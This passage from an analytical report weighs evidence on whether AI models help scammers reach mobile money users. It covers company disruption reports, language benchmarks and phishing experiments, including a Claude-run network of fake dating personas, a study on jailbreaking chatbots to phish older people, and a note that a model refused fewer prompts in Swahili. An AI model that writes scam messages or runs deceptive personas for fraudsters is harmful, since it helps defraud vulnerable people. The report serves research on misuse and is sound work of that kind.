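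Even a sound figure for cryptocurrency scams would be hard to apply to mobile money. The average cryptocurrency scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to figures in Asia Times. Kenyan victims in IPA's survey lost about $65 each over a year. Weeks of conversation, with or without a chatbot, may be worth a scammer's time for the larger sum but not the smaller one.

INTERPOL's global assessment also claims that AI agents can plan and carry out "entire fraud schemes" by themselves, and cites a threat report by Anthropic (2025) as an example. The steps it lists are extortion after a break-in, not social engineering: breaking into systems, choosing valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note.

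### Deepfakes in identity checks

Companies that sell identity checks publish some of the most dramatic numbers about AI and fraud in Africa. According to TechCabal's *69% of Africa's biometric fintech fraud is now AI-generated, says report*, the Lagos-based company Smile ID analysed more than 200 million of its checks across 35 countries. These checks typically compare a selfie with an identity document. In 2025, AI-generated faces, face swaps and similar manipulation accounted for 69% of the biometric fraud cases that Smile ID confirmed.

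The 69% covers attempts to fool a camera check. It leaves out every scam in which a caller persuades a customer to pay, because the customer is a real person using their own account.

A few criminals can also account for a large share of the attempts counted. One syndicate used 100 stolen faces to make over 160,000 attempts in one month. Smile ID also got better at detecting this kind of fraud. Its phone software, which can detect a fake camera feed, caught nearly 90% of suspicious checks in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Simpler checks examine only the finished selfie and often miss such tampering. Some of the reported growth in deepfakes may therefore reflect better detection.

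Smile ID rejected 25% of all checks for suspected fraud in 2024 and 22% in 2025. TechCabal notes that the number of fraud attempts still rose, because customers ran more checks. Both facts are consistent with criminals switching from printed photos to AI-generated faces without fraud making up a larger share of checks.

These figures could still matter for cash-out, because a fraudster who can fool a selfie check can open an account to receive stolen money. But Smile ID found attacks on logins and account recovery five times as common as fraud at registration, so most of the activity it saw involved attempts to take over existing accounts. The overall figures also don't separate mobile money operators from banks, lenders, betting sites and other customers.

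TransUnion's *AI-Powered Fraud Is Reshaping Risk in Africa* reports a 1,200% rise in deepfake-enabled scams in South Africa without giving the starting number, so the rise could be from one case to 13 or from 10,000 to 130,000. INTERPOL's Africa report says that deepfake incidents increased sevenfold "throughout Africa" during 2024. Its source is an earlier Smile ID report, so the figure presumably describes attempts against one company's checks. TransUnion and Smile ID both sell protection against the fraud they count, which doesn't make their numbers false but is a good reason to want the starting counts.

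### What AI companies found in their own records

OpenAI and Anthropic have better evidence, because they can see what scammers asked their models to do. Two OpenAI case studies from February 2025 cover networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia. *Task scam* (2025) describes fake jobs writing product reviews, in which the victim eventually has to pay a fee to withdraw the "earnings". *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes conversations that combined romance with fake investments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a mixture of schemes run from one Cambodian town. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of dating apps.

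| Report | Where the scammers probably were | Languages or targets | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Cambodia | Urdu and English | Translated chats; proofread fake websites |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Cambodia | Japanese, Chinese and English | Translated and wrote short comments |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Cambodia | Chinese to and from English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole | Translated chats; wrote job offers |
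| OpenAI, October 2025 | Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Several countries, including the US; wealthy people in Latin America | Wrote and translated messages; invented investment experts; advised on advertising |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Cambodia | Young men in Indonesia | Answered individual prompts, alongside an automated chatbot |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cambodia | Not stated | Created personas, replies, translations and forged documents |
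| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Dating app users in the US | Held conversations by itself |

Translation is the task that comes up most often. OpenAI's October 2025 report concludes that in most of the scam activity the company disrupted, scammers added AI to their existing methods, mainly to save effort. One Cambodian operation sent people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts, all run by the scammers, discussed investments. The scammers used AI to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

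Of the languages in these reports, Urdu, Swahili and Kinyarwanda matter most for mobile money. The Urdu case is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI doesn't say whether the scammers or their targets wrote in Urdu. The fake jobs offered pay in dollars and used luxury brand names, so the scammers may have been Urdu speakers writing to targets in English.

In the Swahili and Kinyarwanda chats, the users typically translated an incoming message into Chinese and then translated their reply back. OpenAI thinks they were probably talking to people who had accepted the fake jobs. If so, Chinese speakers in Cambodia were running scams in two East African languages they couldn't write. No other report comes as close to showing that a language model allowed a newcomer to enter a market. But OpenAI doesn't say how many people wrote in either language, where they lived or whether they paid. The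 text message it traced went to Britain, and the one payment request it shows was for £20 in cryptocurrency. The scammers might also have been able to do the same thing with free translation software.

Anthropic's dating app case provides the clearest evidence that a model can take over the conversation itself. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. Matching that volume would take about 280 people, each sending one message a minute for ten hours a day.

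The studio made money by selling users more messages and matches, so it profited from long conversations. In mobile money scams, the victim often pays after only a few minutes of talk. Anthropic also says it chose the cases in the report because they were notable and novel, so they don't show what a typical scammer does.

### What the scam workers were still doing

The Next Web argues that scam networks once needed trained staff to hold conversations over several weeks, and that generative AI has removed this limit. The companies' records suggest that some of the need for staff remains. The network in OpenAI's July 2026 report was still recruiting people to chat, although it already had ChatGPT, which could write the messages. It used ChatGPT to make advertisements for these "chatter" jobs, which promised flights, meals and visas.

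The dating app studio also kept human workers, about one for every three AI personas. The workers made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them the app was authentic. A second AI model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid workers by the message and by the call.

Scripts are another possible alternative to AI. People whom traffickers forced to work in scam centres have described following them, according to INTERPOL's global assessment. The scripts are usually for investment fraud, and workers are instructed to try sextortion if that fails. Any estimate of how much AI helps these operations has to compare a chatbot with a worker who already has a script.

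None of the companies' reports measures how much more money scammers made by using the models. In the Urdu case, OpenAI thought that few targets paid, because many were sceptical and the scammers kept asking why people had stopped replying. In the July 2026 case, the scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio counts uses, and one message written for a scam can go to thousands of phones, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes.

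### The missing mobile money case

The Indonesian dating agency is the closest thing to a documented case. Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms*, a summary of news coverage, repeats OpenAI's estimate that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It reports that victims paid by bank transfer or through digital payment wallets. Some of these wallets may have been mobile money accounts, but the term also covers apps linked to a bank account.

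INTERPOL's Africa report describes scammers who record explicit video calls and then demand payment through M-PESA or MTN's mobile money service. It also reports that scammers in Ghana fabricate explicit images with AI, but it doesn't describe a case in which scammers used AI-made images to demand mobile money. Even in such a case, the AI would be generating images rather than conversation.

No arrest or court record in these reports ties a language model to the theft of mobile money. INTERPOL's global assessment suggests that AI is not behind one kind of scheme. In West and Central Africa, criminals pose as marketing companies, charge people fees for fake jobs and pressure them to recruit their relatives. INTERPOL describes their tools as "low-tech" and lists messaging apps, mobile money and recruitment in person.

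This absence is weak evidence that scammers aren't using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only their own users. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, leaves no record with its developer. Several of OpenAI's investigations began with a tip from Meta or its messaging service WhatsApp, and a scam that uses only phone calls and text messages would not produce such a tip. A prisoner who asks a free chatbot for one Swahili message and sends it for a month would be almost invisible among the chatbot's other users. The police are unlikely to supply the missing evidence while most victims don't report the theft and most forensic units know little about AI.

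Better evidence would not cost much to collect. Kenya's cybercrime committee reviewed 51 cases involving mobile money. Suppose investigators had recovered a suspect's phone in each case and compared its chat history with what the victim received. If they had found no AI-written text in any of the cases, they could have concluded with about 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of similar cases involved it. That conclusion would apply only to the kinds of cases that reach the police, and only to scammers who hadn't deleted their chats.

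## Testing whether models write convincingly in users' languages

The scammers in Cambodia who used ChatGPT to chat in Swahili and Kinyarwanda needed text good enough to keep people replying. The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in Swahili, Bangla and Yoruba as in English, but researchers have hardly tested whether their messages sound like a local person's. Sounding local matters most for scammers from elsewhere, since local fraudsters already write the languages their victims read.

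### Why models are better at some languages

A language model learns a language from text, so it usually does worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech for training. Swahili has more of this data than most African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Of the 14 African languages it covered, Swahili had the most data and consistently scored highest. The hardest of the seven tasks was translating from English or French into an African language, which a scammer who doesn't speak the language would need the model to do. It was hardest because the model has to produce the language as well as understand it.

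A model that learned Chichewa mainly from Bible translations and news could write grammatical messages that don't sound like they came from a relative. Swahili also differs between Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, and using the wrong variety could expose a scammer posing as family.

Models process text in tokens, which can be as long as a common word or as short as a single letter. Words from languages that were rare in the training text tend to break into more tokens. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens for the same sentences in 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Hausa needs 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English, Swahili 1.54, Twi 1.57, Yoruba 1.85 and Luganda 2.07. Amharic, which has its own script, needs 7.4 times as many.

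Extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run, but this hardly matters for a text message. A message that takes 30 tokens in English would take only about 220 with 7.4 times as many. The ratios are also poor predictors of how well a model handles a language. Twi and Swahili have nearly the same ratio, although far more Swahili text exists, and Gemini 2.0 could sort Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones.

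Many people also mix languages when they text. Kenyans combine Swahili with English or with Sheng, a Nairobi slang, Ghanaians put Twi and English in one sentence, and Filipinos write Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. Bangla and Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. Even a single word can mix languages, such as "mujoine" in the Malawian scam messages that Taylor and Robert collected, which is the English verb "join" with a Chichewa prefix and suffix.

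Writing like this takes more than swapping in a few English words. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) points out that mixed text also has to sound natural and keep its meaning. The paper tested letting models switch languages freely, asking them to switch naturally, and fixing which language supplied the grammar. All three methods added English to another language, so the tests cover "mujoine" but not a slang like Sheng that has its own vocabulary.

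### What the benchmarks measure

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages. Each figure below is a model's score in one language as a percentage of its score in English. The 2025 figures come from an earlier version of that document, which used a different translation of the questions, so part of the improvement may come from the change in translation.

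| Language | Small model, 2025 (Haiku 4.5) | Small model, 2026 (Haiku 5.5) | Large model, 2025 (Opus 4.1) | Large model, 2026 (Fable 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 92.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Bangla | 90.4% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 52.7% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 98.5% |

If Fable 5.2 answered 930 of 1,000 questions correctly in English, it would answer about 916 correctly in Yoruba. Accuracy now depends more on the model than on the choice among these languages. A scammer writing Yoruba with the small model would still notice a gap, but a smaller one than a year earlier, when the small model got only about half as many answers right in Yoruba as in English.

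Other companies' models also do well. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a shorter version of the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 93.2% across 16 languages, including Bangla, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. But an average can hide a low score in one language. A model with 94% in 15 languages and 81% in Yoruba would also average 93.2%.

The published scores also leave out many languages that mobile money users speak. Global-MMLU has questions in Hausa, Amharic, Filipino (a standard form of Tagalog) and Chichewa (listed under its other name, Nyanja). Anthropic doesn't publish scores for any of these, or for Twi or Luganda.

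A more basic problem is that these questions are multiple-choice, so a model can get full marks in Yoruba without writing a sentence of it. Conversely, Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB*, which tests small open-weight models on 2,569 Swahili school questions, warns that a model can sound fluent and still fail on the vocabulary and reasoning in a secondary-school exam.

Translation tests come closer to what a scammer needs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), human evaluators rated translations from English 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 in Hausa, but only 1.0 to 2.2 in Fongbe, a language of Benin. This suggests that people who don't speak Hausa could already use a chatbot to write it well. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current ones may do better in both languages. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o's Hausa, although every automatic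 measure ranked Claude first, so automatic scores can't replace human readers here.

### What real scam messages look like

How well a model must write depends on the messages it would replace. Taylor and Robert collected 126 scam messages in Malawi between March and August 2023, including 25 from a phone company, and reworded them to produce 338. The scam messages in the enlarged collection average 18 words. Salifu and Nantogmah collected 140 scam messages in Ghana between May and August 2026, which are on average 11 characters longer than the genuine mobile money messages in the same dataset. A foreign writer has few chances to make mistakes in messages this short.

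The Malawian messages are in Chichewa mixed with English words. "Agent", "transporter" and "border" are among the most common expressions, and Johannesburg is called by its local nickname, "Joni". The Ghanaian messages are mostly in English, with occasional local words such as "sika", which means money in Twi. An outsider could therefore write to Ghanaians without knowing any Twi, although a phone call might be harder.

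Neither study counted language errors, and it would be difficult to decide what counts as one. Salifu and Nantogmah list "send give me" as a common phrase in scam messages. It is ordinary Ghanaian English, though a teacher in London would mark it wrong. A model that corrected it would make the message sound less local.

Spelling has the same problem, because a customer who treats misspellings as a warning sign would also distrust some genuine messages from the operator. Standard Chichewa uses "r" instead of "l" after "i" or "e". One scam message that Taylor and Robert print breaks this rule, with "kuchokela" for "kuchokera" ("from"). A genuine Airtel promotion breaks it too, with "mwalandila" for "mwalandira" ("you have received").

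The collections may be missing the most convincing scams, because people sent in messages that they had recognised as scams. The Ghanaian researchers also asked for particular kinds of messages and collected 18 in each of five scam categories, so their collection doesn't show which stories or phrases scammers use most often.

AI probably had little to do with the Malawian messages. In 2023, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. When OpenAI later tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on translated questions, it scored 80.3 in English but 27.3 in Yoruba, 26.1 in Hausa and 6.1 in Amharic. The test didn't include Chichewa, but the language has little digital text, so the model was probably weak in it too. Malawian scammers evidently wrote plausible Chichewa without AI.

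### Sounding like a local or an operator

A message can be correct without sounding local. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) addressed this when they prepared test prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They put English prompts through Google Translate, then had native speakers correct the grammar and meaning and rewrite the prompts to match how people in their communities talk. A scammer who can't read the language can't correct or rewrite a translation this way, but a good model might do both.

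Taylor and Robert's data include an example of what translation software can miss. Airtel invites customers in Malawi to borrow "mayunitsi", literally "units", which is what Malawians call airtime. The human translator wrote "borrow airtime", while Google Translate wrote "rent units". A scammer who relied on the software to read victims' replies would often run into phrases like this.

Better grammar doesn't supply local knowledge either. According to MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, models tested in 16 languages also did poorly on questions about African culture asked in English. So even a model that writes perfect Chichewa might not choose a charity or bus route that would make a story believable in Blantyre.

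Sounding like an operator is easier because the scammer can copy a real message, as those who forge M-PESA confirmations do. A model is more useful in the conversation that follows, when the victim asks something the copied text doesn't cover.

Researchers could test whether a model's text passes as local by asking native speakers to rate it. For Nairobi, they might collect 60 short, harmless messages, such as a parcel notice or a question about a bus fare. Locals would write 20, a chatbot would write 20 from English instructions, and Google Translate would produce 20 from English versions of the same messages. Raters who grew up in Nairobi would read them in random order, without knowing that AI was involved. They would mark any mistakes and guess where the writer grew up.

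Suppose the raters thought locals had written 90% of the locals' messages, 70% of the chatbot's and 40% of those from free translation software. The chatbot's uplift over the software would be 30 percentage points, and it would still trail local writers by 20 points. If the chatbot and the software both scored 70%, the uplift would be zero, however fluent the chatbot seemed. In a separate round, raters could try to tell real operator notices from imitations. The test should also include replies to unexpected questions and messages in the mix of languages local people use.

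Researchers already use parts of this method. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to assertive users, used two independent native-speaker reviews per language to check that its test prompts kept their meaning and sounded natural. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 both rated AI-written language lessons in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores. The two agreed more closely on naturalness than on other qualities, but they differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in languages such as Amharic and Somali. An AI judge might therefore be good enough to discard clumsy drafts, but not to decide whether a message would fool a native speaker.

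### Local fraudsters and outsiders

A model's language ability adds little for a local scammer writing in their first language. But local scammers may not speak the languages used in other parts of their own country. A Twi speaker, for example, may want to reach people in northern Ghana who mainly speak Dagbani. Today that scammer could write in English or find a partner who speaks Dagbani. A model would help only if it wrote Dagbani well, and models are likely to be weakest in smaller languages like this.

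Models could draw some local scammers away from mobile money. OpenAI disrupted one operation, very likely run from Nigeria, that had asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America. If a model makes richer foreigners easier to deceive, a scammer might stop targeting neighbours who have $20 in their accounts. This is speculation, but people who estimate the harm to mobile money users tend to assume that scammers would keep the same targets.

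Outsiders have more to gain, especially groups that work in several languages. The Cambodian operation worked in six languages besides Chinese. Without software, it would have needed staff who could read and write both Chinese and each of the other languages, and people who know both Chinese and Kinyarwanda are not easy to hire. OpenAI saw conversations in which recruits demanded refunds, so at least some of them had probably paid. OpenAI doesn't say which language those conversations were in.

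It isn't known how much better ChatGPT worked for the scammers than free translation software. OpenAI's investigators read the chats with AI translation tools, which would show them what a message meant but not whether it sounded foreign to a Kenyan. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI suggests that scammers' AI-written messages "might be more engaging and less obviously non-native than traditional scams", but it doesn't report asking native speakers. In *Cross-lingual bias in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, so an outsider may also meet fewer refusals in some languages.

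In a press release about Microsoft's annual security report, Salima Amira, its country manager for Morocco, said the company was seeing attackers in Africa use AI to write phishing "tailored to local languages and cultural contexts" (Microsoft, 2025). The release doesn't name a language, quote a message or give the number of such messages Microsoft had found. Its regional figures are for other things, such as the 12.6 million attempted web attacks in Morocco in 2024.

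The claim is plausible, given the Cambodian case. But the release concentrates on North Africa, where the main language is Arabic, which has far more training text than Twi or Luganda. The region also has few mobile money users. Even if Amira was describing real messages in Moroccan Arabic, we could learn little from them about M-PESA customers in Kenya.

Amira also said that many advanced tactics are "first tested" in Africa, but the release gives no example of a tactic that appeared there first. OpenAI's Cambodian case, in which one group used the same tool on Swahili, German and Spanish speakers, suggests instead that scammers may target Africa alongside other regions.

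Claims about Twi have a similar weakness. Salifu and Nantogmah say scammers increasingly use AI to write in languages such as Twi, citing a 2025 article from the trade site MobileIDWorld. But the messages they collected a year later are mostly in English. Scammers might be using AI-written Twi in phone calls or voice notes instead, which a collection of text messages wouldn't capture.

The evidence that models help outsiders is strongest for Swahili, where the models score well and OpenAI has documented a group using one. OpenAI has also documented this use in Kinyarwanda, but there is less evidence about how well current models write it. Models score as high in Bangla and Hindi as in Swahili, but Anthropic recommends giving its models text in the native script, so those scores may not apply when victims reply in Latin letters. Models are probably good enough in Hausa and Yoruba to help an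 outsider, though none of the documented cases involves either language.

The evidence doesn't settle how much an outsider would gain from using AI to write in Twi, Luganda, Chichewa, Amharic or Tagalog. A poor result from an older model would be weak evidence that newer models also write poorly, because the small Claude model improved so much in Yoruba within about a year. An operator in Malawi or Uganda could run the rating test with a few dozen customers and repeat it whenever a much better model comes out.

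## Weighing the experiments on AI-written and AI-run scams

A model that writes perfect Swahili may still fail to persuade anyone to pay. Several research teams have tested AI persuasion on real people, mostly with phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or revealing a password. AI-written emails worked much better than ordinary spam, but usually no better than emails written by a skilled person. In a test of week-long conversations, the AI did better than the people it was compared with, but the test had only 22 participants. None of the teams asked anyone for money or set out to study mobile money users.

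### Where the 54% comes from

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and email lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each person one phishing email. Of those sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email written by a human expert. An AI tool that researched each recipient online and wrote them a personalized email also got 54% to click, or 56% when a person could correct its work first.

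Compared with the spam, the AI looks 4.5 times as effective. Compared with the expert, its uplift is zero. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for the AI and the expert could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. (The paper gives 25 as the size of both groups, but 54% of 25 is 13.5 people, so a number must be slightly off somewhere.)

The spam was a weak comparison, because the researchers took it from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The expert wrote one email for everyone in that group, about research jobs for students from any field, and it did as well as the emails the AI wrote after researching each recipient. The researchers doubt that one email would work on a larger and more varied audience. But customers of one mobile money operator, like university students, have a lot in common, and any of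 them could plausibly get a message about their account.

AI appeared to catch up with people quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a similar test on 112 people, 30–44% clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed a human expert's method. A year later, the click rate was 54% for both. Better models probably explain some of the AI's gain, but they can't explain why the human-written emails did worse in the later test. Differences between the tests in the emails and the people who received them may account for much of the change.

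Two other papers also report the 54%, but they probably don't add independent evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) republished the same click rates in a journal. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, attributes "up to 54%" against roughly 12% to an industry report. The matching numbers suggest that the industry report's figure comes from the same experiment, in which case all three sources rely on the same 101 people.

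### A test on 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at a German university. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. For 3,310 of these, small open-weight models wrote a profile and then a personalised email. A senior researcher wrote personalised emails to another 100, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

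Everybody else got a generic email, which for half of them was a survey invitation written by GPT-4o and for the other half a password-reset message written by a person. The university had warned all staff that a phishing exercise was coming but hadn't said when.

The headline finding is that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% for generic emails to 10.0%. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. It rises to 10.4% as a share of emails that arrived, which is the basis for the figures below.) But the two groups contained different kinds of people. About 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to employees with no public information online, who clicked on generic emails less often than employees with public information did.

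The researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 got a click, or 5.9%. AI personalisation raised the click rate to 1.8 times that. The increase is 2.1 times against the human-written generic email alone and 1.5 times against the AI-written one, though the 1.5 could be due to chance. The paper's more precise figure of 2.74 seems to come from counting the senior researcher's 24 clicks among the personalised emails, which credits the AI with some of a human's work.

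Of the 99 people who received the senior researcher's emails, 24 clicked (24.2%), compared with 10.4% for the models' emails. With so few people, the true rate for the researcher's emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' rate. The researchers chose small models that an attacker could run privately. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles, so a stronger model might close some of the gap.

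Personalised emails got more clicks when the models had less information about the person. Among people with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on the personalised email, compared with 6.3% of those with the longest. Both groups clicked on generic emails 5.5% of the time, which suggests that the gap did not arise because people with long profiles were more careful. AI personalisation therefore more than doubled the click rate for people with the shortest profiles but barely raised it for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that, with long profiles, the models paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts about the person.

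A mobile money scammer seldom has a long profile of a target and may know only a name and a recent payment, perhaps from a cash agent's transaction book. The results suggest that a few facts could be enough, but they don't show that a scammer needs a language model to use them, since anyone can copy a message and fill in the name.

### The same brief for two writers

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, compared human and AI writing more cleanly. They tested 9,129 employees of a large US university, including student workers. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from the same short instructions. The researchers then edited the professional's versions slightly so that the sender, subject and urgency matched GPT-4's. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university.

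Besides clicks, the researchers counted how many people typed information into the linked page. This is closer to a payment rate than clicks are.

| Story | Writer | People | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Request from a supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
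| Glasses for a solar eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Offer of remote work | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Offer of remote work | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The story mattered far more than the writer. About ten times as many people entered data for the supervisor's request as for the job offer. Across all three stories, 5.4% entered data after GPT-4's emails and 4.8% after the professional's, a gap that could easily be chance. (The paper marks the gap in clicks, 12.2% against 10.9%, as statistically significant, but the usual two-sided test puts it just outside the 5% threshold.)

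Even this study was too small to rule out a modest uplift. It would have needed about 20,000 people per writer, more than four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4.8% and 5.4%.

GPT-4 clearly beat the professional only on the eclipse glasses. But each writer produced just one email per story, so the study tested only six emails, on 9,129 people. A second eclipse email from the professional might have beaten GPT-4's, so the result is much stronger evidence about those two emails than about human and AI writing in general.

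The table also shows why it would be a mistake to estimate payments as a fixed share of clicks. About half of the people who clicked on the supervisor's request then entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer.

### Results without a fair human comparison

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test, run with the news agency Reuters, in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent 268 AI-written emails. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. The paper describes these people as "successfully compromised", but they had only opened a link to an explanation of the study.

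All the emails came from AI models, so the test doesn't show how many more or fewer people they fooled than human-written emails would have. The study does show that several popular chatbots wrote phishing emails that fooled some older people, who are frequent targets of fraud.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had AI models write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. They showed some of these emails to one group of Americans and real phishing emails to another, 70 people in total. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI's emails 2.75 on average and the real phishing emails 4.44.

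The comparison is biased in the AI's favour. The real phishing came from a database of reported emails, so somebody had already caught each one. The AI's emails were addressed to other people, so the raters couldn't notice if a personal detail was wrong. The raters also found the AI's emails slightly less suspicious than genuine emails (which scored 3.11) from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, so they were probably judging how polished the emails looked.

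In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers for their workplace, job title, duties, and the name of a colleague on a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails that used varying amounts of this information. The participants knew the emails were simulated and chose what they would do with each one.

Each added level of detail raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. If 20% of people would open the link in an email that named only their workplace, this implies that about 34% would open it in an email that used every level of detail. Participants also said that wrong or out-of-place details made them suspicious. This supports the idea that accurate private information gives a scammer an advantage, but the clicks were hypothetical. Because the study had no human-written emails, it also can't show how much of the advantage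 comes from AI.

### A week of conversation

A long conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade than one email does. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this for romance scams, in which the scammer spends weeks building trust before mentioning money. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, made small typing errors and waited before replying. Participants thought both were human.

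At the end of the week, participants rated the AI higher on trust, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

These numbers are too small to settle the question. The gap in installations would be statistically significant on a standard exact test for paired answers only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app.

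The human partners were beginners who did this as part of their normal jobs, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests they preferred it, and one called it a very good listener. But a tired scammer with a quota and dozens of open chats may not be a good listener either, so the AI's patience could be a real advantage.

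The researchers also interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds. All 34 insiders they asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, reported using ChatGPT daily for tasks such as translating and drafting replies. For these operations, the alternative to a fully automated conversation is a worker who already uses a chatbot, and the experiment didn't compare the two. Insiders also said that senior staff took over to get the money, so it isn't clear that a model good at winning trust could complete the scam.

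Mobile money scams usually happen too quickly for a week of friendly chat. The Ghanaian tiler lost his money after one early-morning call. Findings from such a chat may be somewhat relevant to fake-job and romance scams that collect payment through mobile money, but they have very little relevance to forged payment confirmations.

Studies of shorter conversations and calls would be more relevant. Of the 56 studies of AI-written phishing that Chen and colleagues list, six concern conversations, three phone calls and three text messages. Most of the rest concern email. The newer work includes systems that connect ChatGPT to speech software to hold live calls, and a 2026 system in which Gemini 2.5 Flash adapts its approach over several messages. On a call, people also react to how the voice sounds, so results from text don't necessarily apply to calls. Of the three text-message studies, only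 one compares AI with human writers.

### How the comparison changes the uplift

The same AI-written emails can look like a breakthrough or a disappointment, depending on the alternative.

| Study | What the AI did | Compared with | Success rates | AI's rate divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Researched and wrote individual emails | Toned-down spam | 54% and 12% clicked | 4.5 |
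| Heiding and colleagues | The same | One email by an expert | 54% and 54% clicked | 1.0 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Wrote personalised emails | Generic emails, mostly to people with no public information | 10.4% and 3.9% clicked | 2.6 |
| Czybik and colleagues | The same | Generic emails to similar people | 10.4% and 5.9% clicked | 1.8 |
| Czybik and colleagues | The same | Personalised emails by a researcher | 10.4% and 24.2% clicked | 0.4 |
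| Bethany and colleagues | Wrote emails from a short brief | A professional with the same brief | 5.4% and 4.8% entered data | 1.1 |
| Gressel and colleagues | Chatted for a week | University employees | 46% and 18% installed an app | 2.6 |

Which row applies depends on what a scammer would do without AI. Someone in Accra who copies a message that already works has a tested story in the right language. The closest match is therefore the professional in the study by Bethany and colleagues, where the uplift was around 1.1 or nothing, rather than the spam sender in the first row.

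A scammer who has customers' names and payment details could write to each of them by hand. In the German test, this worked more than twice as well as using AI, but it took seven minutes per person. The reason to use AI would therefore be its lower cost.

Without generative AI, an outsider who doesn't speak the language would have to use free translation software or hire a speaker. None of the rows covers a comparison between AI and those options. AI could help these scammers the most, because their other options may be poor.

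### From university inboxes to mobile money

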